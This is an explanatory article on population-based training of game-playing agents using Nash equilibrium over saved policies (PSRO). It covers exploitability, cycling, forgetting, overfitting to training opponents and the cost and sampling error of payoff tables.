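# Choosing Training Opponents by Nash Equilibrium over a Population of Agents, and the Limits of Testing against Past Policies

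## Competitive games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

Population training teaches a computer program to play a competitive game by having it practise against a growing collection of saved players, most of them earlier products of the same training. One family of these methods, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses the Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, to choose the practice opponents. In their survey of the family, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit algorithms inspired by PSRO with state-of-the-art results in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a short form of the board game Stratego.

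The agents learn by reinforcement learning. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its actions. An episode is one complete run of the task, which in a game means one match. In a competitive game, each agent's surroundings include another agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that when both learn at once, the environment appears to each of them to change. A move that earned a reward earlier in training may fail later because the opponent has changed.

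### Payoffs and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. The payoff of one policy against another is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, which ranges from −1 to +1. A policy that wins 60% of its matches and loses 40% has a payoff of +0.2, and its opponent has −0.2. Draws count as zero, so a policy with 50% wins, 20% draws and 30% losses also has a payoff of +0.2. Other scales are also used. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the win probability minus one half, which is half as large when there are no draws.

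Many games favour one side, usually the player who moves first. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) removes this advantage by counting two games as one, with each player taking each side once. This makes the game symmetric, so any policy scores zero on average against a copy of itself.

Game theorists often compress a long game into a single choice. Each player picks a complete policy in advance, the two policies play the match, and the result goes into a table with a row for every policy of the first player and a column for every policy of the second. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to write out in full, with payoffs to the row player:

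| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. Against a player who always shows rock, the best response is to always show paper, which has a payoff of +1. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that when one agent's policy is fixed, it is just another part of the environment, so the other agent faces an ordinary single-agent task and standard reinforcement learning can look for the best response. A best response to one opponent may still do badly against others, as always showing paper does against scissors, where it loses every time.

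A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy before the match and plays it to the end. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture plays each hand a third of the time, and every opponent averages zero against it because a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely. An uneven mixture can be beaten on average. For example, if a player chooses rock half the time and the other two hands a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average payoff of +0.25.

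### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium has both players using the even mixture. In two-player zero-sum games the concept has unusual force because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts in terms of policies:

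$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} \mathbb{E}[R(\mu,\nu)] = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} \mathbb{E}[R(\mu,\nu)]$$

Here $R$ is the payoff to the first player, who uses strategy $\mu$ against the second player's $\nu$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance. On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the second responds so as to minimize the first player's average payoff. On the right, the second player commits first. The theorem is that both orders give the same number, called the value of the game. If the first player uses an equilibrium strategy, they receive at least this value on average, whatever the opponent does. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so an equilibrium strategy ties or beats every opponent on average.

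Most strategies fall short of this, and exploitability measures by how much. Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two players' strategies and $U_1$ and $U_2$ for their payoffs. Each side could switch to its best response while the other stays put; exploitability is half the sum of what the two switches would gain:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\max_{\pi} U_1(\pi,\sigma_2) - U_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\big] + \big[\max_{\pi} U_2(\sigma_1,\pi) - U_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\big]\Big)$$

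The result is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since $U_2 = -U_1$, the two subtracted terms cancel, leaving the average of the two best-response payoffs. In a symmetric game with the same strategy on both sides, these two payoffs are equal, so exploitability is the payoff a worst-case opponent gets. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, while the half-rock mixture has 0.25 and the even mixture has 0. In a game without draws, an exploitability of 0.1 means that the most damaging opponent wins 55% of its matches.

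*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this halved version. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) and the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues use the full sum, so their figures would be twice as large for the same pair of strategies.

It makes sense to treat low exploitability as the meaning of "robust" in these games because, unlike a win rate, exploitability doesn't depend on which opponents happened to play. It is the result against an opponent who knows the strategy completely, including its probabilities, and has unlimited time to prepare, but doesn't know which policy the player will draw for a given match. If that opponent cannot win more than a little, nobody can. The drawback is caution, since the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors only breaks even against a player who always shows rock, while always playing paper would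 win every round. Balduzzi and colleagues draw the same distinction between reacting conservatively to a new opponent, with a Nash mixture that secures a tie, and exploiting that opponent as fully as possible.

The guarantee weakens once a third player joins, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In one such game, three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them switch to always showing heads, the third, still tossing a coin, loses two points half the time and breaks even otherwise, for an average loss of one point per round. This can happen because Nash equilibrium only rules out profitable changes by one player at a time.

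Shared interests cause a different problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) makes the general point that in coordination games, players who each choose a Nash strategy can both end up with less than either could have secured alone. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against every opponent. The case for training against a Nash equilibrium is therefore strongest in two-player zero-sum games.

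### Transitive and non-transitive games

A game is transitive if A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C. Players can then be ranked from weakest to strongest. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A, as with the three hands of rock-paper-scissors. There may then be no best single policy, and Balduzzi and colleagues treat the Nash mixture as a loose substitute for one.

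Their paper defines a transitive game more strictly, as one in which every policy has a rating and the payoff between two policies is the difference in their ratings. With that definition, they prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each policy's wins and losses cancel out on average. In an invented example, A scores +0.4 against B, B scores +0.4 against C, and C scores +0.1 against A. Averaged over all three policies, counting 0 for a policy against itself, the scores are +0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. Using these averages as ratings and subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3. The ratings are correct as averages, but they don't show that C, rated lowest, beats A, rated highest.

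Real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), a study of the chess rating system, places them on a spectrum between the two extremes. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. In their argument, players use early moves to send each other information. If each player can send enough before the result is settled, policies can identify one another and then deliberately win or lose according to any chosen table of results. Even noughts and crosses allows 47 policies with any pattern of wins and losses among them.

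No sensible player would use most of these policies, and the proof does not show that a learning agent will encounter them. The paper's hypothesis is that cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels and become rare near the top. But a learning agent has to pass through the intermediate levels, and cycles there can trap self-play, in which the agent trains against its own current version. Each version may beat the one before it while the sequence keeps returning to earlier strategies.

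### From fictitious play to the training loop

Fictitious play, one of the oldest remedies, has each player respond to the opponent's whole record instead of the latest move. George W. Brown published it in 1951 as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. In each round, a player treats the tally of the opponent's past moves as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a history of one rock is paper. After one rock and one paper it is still paper, but as the opponent plays more paper, scissors becomes the better choice. Over a long run, each move's share of the tally approaches one third. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play finds the value of every finite two-player zero-sum game. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, noted that Brown had the players update in turn,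 while nearly all later authors have them update simultaneously; Robinson's proof covers both. In the version used for training agents, each new policy is a best response to the uniform mixture of all earlier policies.

Double oracle replaces the uniform mixture with an equilibrium. McMahan, Gordon and Blum developed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides sensors along the way. A table of every route and sensor placement would be enormous, so the algorithm starts with one choice for each side. It solves that small game for an equilibrium, finds each side's best response to it from the full range of choices, adds both responses to the table and repeats until neither side finds anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with only rock both add paper. In the new equilibrium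 both play paper, so both add scissors, and the next equilibrium is the even mixture. Rock-paper-scissors needs every strategy, but larger games often don't. The robot, for example, never has to consider a route that loops back on itself. On a map with 92 possible sensor placements, the algorithm finished in 18 seconds after 30 rounds, while solving the whole problem directly took almost two and a half hours.

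McMahan and colleagues could calculate best responses exactly. Nobody can do that for StarCraft, where the number of possible policies is beyond enumeration. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a neural network learn an approximate best response, and called the general procedure policy-space response oracles. It includes both older methods as special cases: uniform probabilities over the saved policies give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium gives double oracle. The saved policies form the population, which in their version begins with a single policy that moves at random. Each pass through the loop then has four steps:

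1. **Score the saved policies.** Every pair plays enough matches to estimate its average payoff, and the results fill the payoff table.
2. **Solve the table.** A procedure called the meta-solver turns the table into a meta-strategy, which gives the probability of choosing each saved policy as an opponent. In double oracle these probabilities come from a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. **Train against the result.** A new policy learns by reinforcement learning. For each episode the system draws an opponent from the meta-strategy, and that opponent is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns.
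4. **Save the new policy.** It joins the population, the table gains a row and a column, and the loop returns to the first step.

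## Why self-play and fixed opponents can leave an agent brittle

Self-play and practice against one fixed program, such as the computer player built into a video game, are simpler than keeping and scoring a population of agents, and both can produce strong agents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls self-play extremely effective because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, and credits it with superhuman play in chess and Go. But an agent trained either way may win throughout training and then lose to an opponent it has never met. It may have cycled through the same strategies, forgotten earlier skills or fitted itself too closely to its training opponent.

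### Cycling

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a penny if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time.

Suppose both players start by always showing heads, then take turns switching to a best response. The mismatcher is losing, so it switches to tails. The matcher follows it to tails, the mismatcher goes back to heads, the matcher follows again, and after four updates both are back where they started. Every update turns a certain loss into a certain win, so a log of each policy's results against the opponent it had just trained on would contain only wins. Yet exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, throughout.

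Neural networks learn in small steps instead of sudden switches, but this doesn't solve the problem. Let $a$ be the matcher's probability of showing heads minus one half, and $b$ the same for the mismatcher. The matcher's average payoff is then $4ab$, and the mismatcher's is $-4ab$. If each player keeps adjusting its own probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, they move as follows:

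$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -4a$$

The matcher drifts towards heads whenever the mismatcher favours heads, and the mismatcher drifts away from heads whenever the matcher favours heads. Under these equations $a^2 + b^2$ never changes, so the players circle the equilibrium. If both players instead take steps of a finite size $\eta$ at the same time, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + 16\eta^2$, so they spiral outwards.

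Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, observed this circling around the equilibrium when agents trained by self-play against the latest agent. It occurred in matching pennies, in a lopsided version with equilibrium probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, and in rock-paper-scissors. Their alternative method trained four pairs of agents at once and matched each agent with its hardest current opponent in the group. It settled close to the equilibrium, even when the agents received only their own rewards and had to estimate each update from 1,024 sampled games.

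The policies average out to the equilibrium over a full cycle, so methods that keep the whole history, such as fictitious play, can succeed where self-play fails. Self-play produces only the latest policy, whose weakness depends on when training stopped. Regularised self-play can damp the cycling by penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy.

Cycles are harder to confirm in larger games. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained an agent to play simulated badminton and tested saved versions of it against a pool of 30 checkpoints from the same run, with 200 rallies per pairing. Some results depended on the styles of the two versions and not only on how long each had trained. Ding treats this as a sign of possible non-transitivity, and win rates from a single run can't support a much stronger claim.

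### Forgetting

An agent can forget how to beat earlier opponents even in a game without cycles, because forgetting comes from how the agent learns rather than from the game. A neural network stores all its skills in one set of weights. Training changes those weights to improve results against the current opponent, without protecting the replies that worked against earlier ones. If an earlier style stops appearing, the agent can lose its ability to counter it. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the well-known problems of self-play, along with overfitting to a single opponent.

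*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports forgetting in both a wind-farm controller and the adversary that interferes with its sensor readings. In the paper's Arms Race scheme, the controller performed worst at the fourth iteration, when it had "forgotten" how to run the farm in a clean environment. Later adversaries were also less effective against a fixed expert controller than those from the first iteration. Self-play did better, producing a controller that kept its performance in the clean environment and the strongest adversary of the three schemes tested, but that adversary ended up dominating the controller.

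Training against several recent versions of an agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may all play alike. In the badminton experiments, Ding drew opponents mainly from the latest saved versions for the first 3 million steps, and progress tended to level off near the end of that stage. For the next 3 million steps, 70% of the opponents came from a broader set of older versions, 20% were recent versions and 10% followed simple hand-written rules. Ding suggests that the agent may have overfitted to a narrow local style, though the plateau could have other causes. Ding also warns that a policy can improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. Researchers have measured this kind of forgetting more directly in StarCraft II.

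### Overfitting to the training partner

As explained earlier, a fixed opponent leaves the learner with an ordinary single-agent task. Suppose that in situation $s$ the learner takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$, and that $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. If the opponent always follows the same policy $\pi$, the learner can average over its actions:

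$$P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)$$

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side, but $P_{\text{new}}$ combines the rules of the game with one player's habits. If this opponent never returns a certain shot, the learner can rely on that as much as on the way the ball bounces. The learner gets the same reward whether it wins a point through general skill or through a trick that works only against this opponent.

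*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan et al., 2022) describes such a trick in Pong, an early video game based on table tennis. The researchers trained an agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method, against the game's built-in opponent. After a few million steps, the agent had perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in opponent could not return. The researchers then froze the agent after 45 million steps and trained a new opponent to beat it. Within about a million steps, the new opponent was reaching the maximum score of 21.

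They compared this agent with two kinds that trained against earlier versions of themselves:

- **Pool** kept a queue of five saved versions. Every 250,000 steps it added the current version and drew a new opponent from the queue.
- **Chainer** trained each agent only against its immediate predecessor, starting with the standard agent. Once it averaged a score of 15 over ten matches, it became the opponent for the next agent in the chain.

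These agents resisted new opponents for longer. Even after six million steps of practice, the opponents scored less against them, and less against the later ones than the earlier ones. The researchers also used a linear formula to predict where the ball would land from the activity in each network's last layer. It explained 41% of the variation for the standard agent, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. The gap is modest, but it fits the idea that an agent with a reliable kill shot has less need to follow the ball.

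Neither kind forgot how to beat the standard agent. The last Pool agent averaged 20.4 against it, and the last Chainer agent averaged 20. Each agent in the chain faced only the one before it, yet the seventh could still beat the first opponent, so training against only the most recent agent does not always cause forgetting. Pong may be simple enough that the skills needed against a stronger player also work against a weaker one.

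Self-play can cause the same kind of overfitting, in this case to the agent's own style of play. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested this in team contests in the video game Minecraft, using an agent based on a language model. The agent played an identical copy of itself for 20 episodes and was regularly tested against a set of built-in opponents. In one scenario, Mushroom War, its average points difference in these tests improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In another, Dash & Dine, it fell from +3 to −5.2 after 20. The paper argues that any practice helps in Mushroom War because the opponent's strategy hardly affects a team's own work, whereas in Dash & Dine it has a large effect. The evidence is thin, with three repetitions and one episode per opponent in each test, but the explanation is plausible and suggests that self-play is more likely to cause overfitting in games where the opponent's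 strategy matters a lot.

### Network defenders and scripted attackers

Researchers in automated network defence have trained their agents against the same few opponents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition to build agents that protect a simulated company network. The competition had two active attackers, both scripted. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for a critical server, while Meander explores and takes over each part of the network before moving on to the next.

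Kiely and colleagues concluded that a single policy trained against one attacker performs poorly against others, while one trained against all of them copes with each but does worse than a specialist would. The entries that generally did best trained a specialist for each attacker, plus a selector to recognise which one was present. This is a sensible way to win the competition, but it assumes that every attacker will resemble one of the two scripts.

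Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, tested that assumption on the winning entry. They measured the share of time steps in which an attacker disrupted the critical server. Both scripted attackers scored zero. A newly trained attacker scored 0.66 by using a new strategy, with no abilities that the scripts lacked.

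Finding that plan took some skill. An attacker trained with the competition's own reward reached only 0.03. The successful attacker received rewards for each stage of progress towards the server. A defender can therefore look safe because the attacker used to test it learned badly.

A second defender, KEEP, had also been prepared only for the scripted attackers, but it held the newly trained attacker to zero as long as that attacker used the original actions. KEEP processes the network as a graph and was designed to work on networks of different shapes, which may have helped. It failed once attackers gained new abilities. They scored 0.71 with a stealthier way of breaking into machines, 0.43 with the power to flood machines with traffic, and 0.63 with both. Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts. The learned attacker's score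 fell to 0.08 with the stealthier break-in and to zero in the other two cases, and KEEP lost only a little of its reward against the scripts.

Overfitting to an attacker is often partial. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trained a defender against one scripted CAGE attacker and tested it against the other. On a scale where zero is perfect, defenders trained against Meander averaged −15.9 against B-line. Those trained against B-line averaged −20.8 against Meander, and their results varied almost three times as much. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) used two types of attacker that learned alongside the defender. One type's goal was to control 80% of the network, and the other's was to get the data on a single machine. The specialists' skills carried over in part to the other type, but defenders trained against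 both types did better on average, although they had met each type only about half as often. All the defenders performed poorly, however. The best average win rate was 17.6%, and no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the attacker seeking the data.

### Joint policy correlation

Training against an opponent that keeps learning doesn't prevent overfitting either. Lanctot and colleagues showed this in the 2017 paper that introduced PSRO, with an experiment on what they call joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which both learn at once and each treats the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed. Then they paired the first player from one run with the second player from another.

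The main test was laser tag on a grid. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can fire a beam of light. An agent that hits the other twice scores a point, and the victim jumps to a starting position elsewhere on the map. Every combination of players met for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward for partners from the same run and $\bar{O}$ the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

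$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

The training runs differed only in their random seeds. On the smallest map, partners from the same run earned 30.44 points together, while partners from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the two larger maps, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%.

The researchers then trained agents with a faster, approximate form of PSRO called deep cognitive hierarchies. This method trains a fixed number of levels in parallel above a bottom level that moves at random. Each level learns against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below, so no agent can rely on the habits of one partner. With ten levels, the losses fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

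| Game and map | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Hierarchy: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
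| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The published figures for the middle map are slightly inconsistent. The averages imply losses of 60.7% and 13.1%, not the reported 62.5% and 8.2%, but the improvement is large either way.

Two other games, gathering and pathfind, showed almost no effect. In gathering, the agents collect apples and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, each agent has to reach a destination, and both earn a point once both have arrived. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games don't require coordination, so each agent's policy is more or less independent of its partner's. In laser tag, the losses grew with the size of the map because the agents could see less of it at a time. An agent that can't see its opponent has to guess where it is, and a guess based on how its training opponent moved is likely to be wrong about a new one.

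Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels brought the loss down to 24.6% and five to 15.6%, close to the 15.0% for ten. Playing the full mixture worked better than playing only the top-level policy on the first two maps and slightly worse on the third. The top-level policy alone had losses of 14.7%, 27% and 11.8% on the three maps. Generality also reduced reward where it wasn't needed, since in pathfind the hierarchy's agents earned 17% less with partners from their own run than independent learners did.

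These rewards are the sum of both players' points, and laser tag as played here is not zero-sum, since a tagged player loses no points. The losses therefore measure how badly a pair performs when its members have not trained together, not how heavily one player beats the other. They are strong evidence of overfitting to a partner, but they provide little evidence about exploitability.

### The spinning top

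Whether a learner needs a population depends partly on the game's structure. Czarnecki and colleagues compare real games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of different styles that beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is widest in the middle, where many flawed styles each counter some of the others. It narrows again towards the highest skill levels because strong players have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

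Suppose, as a simplification, that a game divides into layers, that every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and that cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains a whole layer and training finds a policy that beats all of it, the new policy must come from a higher layer. It cannot come from the same layer, because it would have to beat itself, or from a lower one, because those policies lose to the layer above. If the population contains only part of the layer, the new policy might be another member of the same cycle.

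In this model, the population has to be as large as the layer the learner is passing through, so a population the size of the widest layer is always enough. In a fully transitive game, each layer contains a single policy, so self-play, which uses a population of one, is enough. Nobody knows the layer sizes in real games, so a developer can use the theory to understand why populations help, but not to decide how many policies to keep.

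Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, a tiny version of Go and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. To measure width, they found the Nash equilibrium of the whole set, removed the players it used, and repeated this until no players were left. The size of each removed group indicates how much cycling there is at that level. All nine games had the expected shape.

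They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. To be deliberately pessimistic, they replaced the oldest member at each step with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck in a cycle, and above a critical size almost all runs reached the best players. No population was large enough in the artificial Disc game, which is purely cyclic, while self-play was sufficient in an artificial game that was purely transitive.

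Human chess shows a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games played on Lichess in 2020 and found the most cycling among mid-rated players, with less among low- and high-rated players. It also found that training results changed abruptly once the population was large enough.

The case for a population is therefore strongest when an agent starts from scratch and has to pass through the middle levels of skill, where styles of play vary most. An agent that first imitates human experts, or that searches ahead before each move, starts at a higher level and has fewer styles to cover. This may partly explain why self-play combined with search worked so well in chess and Go. But a few different styles remain even at the top level of those games, and newly trained opponents have since found ways to beat very strong Go programs.

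### When self-play works better

With limited training, self-play can beat the alternatives. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared three training schemes in Big 2, a four-player card game in which the first to get rid of all their cards wins. One agent played its current self, one played saved versions from its own run, and one played only "Smart", a fixed program with hand-written rules. All three used the same learning method and trained for 320,000 games. An average player would win 25% of the time.

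| Training opponents | Win rate against random players | Win rate against a simple greedy program | Win rate against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that the agent trained only against Smart did worst against it. In principle, unlimited training against a fixed opponent should find the best response to it. Patwa suggests that Smart, which always makes the same move in the same position, kept games within a small range of positions, so the agent explored too little. Self-play began with weak opponents and became harder as the agent improved. The saved versions offered more variety, but the agent spent some of its practice on mistakes it had already learned to punish.

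Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In self-play, the agent occupied all four seats and learned from each, so the same number of games gave it about four times as many decisions to learn from as when it played one seat against Smart. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the difference of three percentage points between self-play and saved versions could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that self-play builds general strength quickly, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the resulting agent is, because the test opponents were all simple programs and none had trained to find the agent's weaknesses.

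In a small soccer game on a grid, Zhong and colleagues found that agents trained against randomly chosen past versions learned more slowly than those trained under any other scheme, including self-play against the latest agent, because they played so many games against weak opponents. An agent learns little from playing an old opponent it already beats, but if it stops playing that opponent entirely, it may lose the ability to beat it.

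## Scoring saved policies against one another

The kind of payoff table that PSRO fills in the first step of its loop predates PSRO. In the early 2000s, researchers studying auctions and automated trading wanted to analyse games too complicated to write down as equations. They chose a few plausible strategies, simulated them against one another, and treated the table of average payoffs as a small game. The method became known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, warn that such a table is only a model of the real game. It covers a small share of the possible strategies, and its payoffs are estimates.

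### Filling the table

In a symmetric two-player game, one set of matches fills two cells of the payoff table, because one policy's payoff is the other's with the sign reversed. The diagonal is always zero. Each policy plays half its games on each side, and should play every map and starting position from both sides.

In some games, the two sides have different roles, such as attacking and defending a network. Each side then has its own population, and the table must include a result for every attacker against every defender.

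Saved policies are frozen, so their old results against one another stay valid. When they add a new policy, Lanctot and colleagues simulate only the missing entries in the payoff table. In a symmetric game with 50 saved policies, that means 50 new pairings.

### A table with a cycle

Suppose a population contains four policies, A, B, C and D, and the game has no draws. Each row of this invented table gives one policy's win rates:

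| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 20% | – | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 40% | 43.3% |
| D | 25% | 25% | 60% | – | 36.7% |

Average win rate ranks the policies A, B, C, D. This gets two of the six pairings wrong, because C beats A and D beats C. Swapping C and D fixes the second error, but no order gets all six pairings right. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any ranking must place at least one of these three above a policy that beats it.

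Ratings on a finer scale have the same problem. In the Elo system used in chess, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents. A's odds against B are 4 to 1 and B's odds against C are 7 to 3, which implies that A should beat C about 90% of the time, but A actually beats C 40% of the time. The averages also depend on which policies are in the population. If it contained several copies of C, A's average would fall even though A plays the same way. Some other scores avoid this problem.

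Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found a cycle of this kind in the published results of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A version that relied only on a network that judges positions beat one that relied only on a network that suggests moves. The second version beat Zen, an older commercial program, but Zen beat the first. Among the AlphaGo versions alone, the researchers saw steady improvement and no cycles. A table of closely related policies can therefore look more transitive than the game is.

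### Sampling error

Each entry is an average over a limited number of games, so it is partly luck. If a policy's true win rate is $p$ and it plays $n$ independent games without draws, the standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If C's true win rate against A is 60%, measuring it over 100 games gives a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so a measured rate between 50% and 70% would not be surprising. Halving the error takes four times as many games, and reducing it to one point takes about 2,400 games. On the payoff scale, the errors are twice as large, at 0.098 after 100 games and 0.02 after 2,400.

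The formula assumes that the games are independent. In a game without chance, such as chess, two policies that always make the same move in the same position would play the same game 100 times. Varying the starting positions avoids this.

### The cost of a full table

A population of $K$ policies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 policies make 1,225 pairs. Playing 100 games per pair takes 122,500 games. Playing 2,400 per pair takes 2.94 million, and adding a 51st policy at that rate takes another 120,000.

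The cost rises much faster with the number of players, because the table then needs an entry for every combination of policies. If each of $N$ players has $M$ policies, there are $M^N$ combinations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, give the number of new games needed when every player has just gained one policy, with $G$ games per combination:

$$\left(M^N - (M-1)^N\right) \times G$$

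Increasing the number of policies per player from nine to ten, with 1,000 games per combination, requires 19,000 more scoring games with two players and about 3.4 million more with four. Liu and colleagues estimate that training one new policy takes only around 10,000 games, and conclude that scoring is the main bottleneck in PSRO. That conclusion depends on the game, because a policy for a complex video game may need many millions of training games. With two players, scoring would then be a much smaller share of the total.

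When the players are interchangeable, the game is symmetric and fewer combinations need scoring, because only the number of players using each policy matters. Four players choosing from the same ten policies have 10,000 possible combinations but only 715 distinct ones. As Wellman and colleagues point out, the number still grows exponentially when players and policies increase together. Running the games in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the amount of computing.

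### How errors reach the equilibrium

The meta-solver normally treats the table as exact, so a small error can greatly change the choice of opponents. In the four-policy example, C is the only policy that beats A. If C happens to win fewer than half of its measured games against A, A appears to beat everyone. The equilibrium of the estimated table is then to play A every time, and the next policy trains only against A, even though the true equilibrium mixes A, B and C. This happens less than 2% of the time with 100 games per pair, and about 15% of the time with 25.

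Wellman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 100 randomly generated auction games, each with 27 possible combinations of bidding strategies. With 100 samples per combination, many of the apparent equilibria were false when checked against 10,000 samples. The false equilibria steadily disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000.

There is a limit to the damage. Tuyls and colleagues proved that if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, then neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from an equilibrium of the estimated table. Write $u$ for a player's true payoff, $\hat{u}$ for the estimate, $(\hat{\sigma}_1,\hat{\sigma}_2)$ for the estimated equilibrium and $\pi$ for any policy the first player might switch to. Then

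$$u(\pi,\hat{\sigma}_2) \le \hat{u}(\pi,\hat{\sigma}_2)+\varepsilon \le \hat{u}(\hat{\sigma}_1,\hat{\sigma}_2)+\varepsilon \le u(\hat{\sigma}_1,\hat{\sigma}_2)+2\varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the table underestimates the payoff from switching by at most $\varepsilon$. The second holds because no switch raises the estimated payoff at an equilibrium of the estimated table. The third holds because the table overestimates the equilibrium payoff by at most $\varepsilon$.

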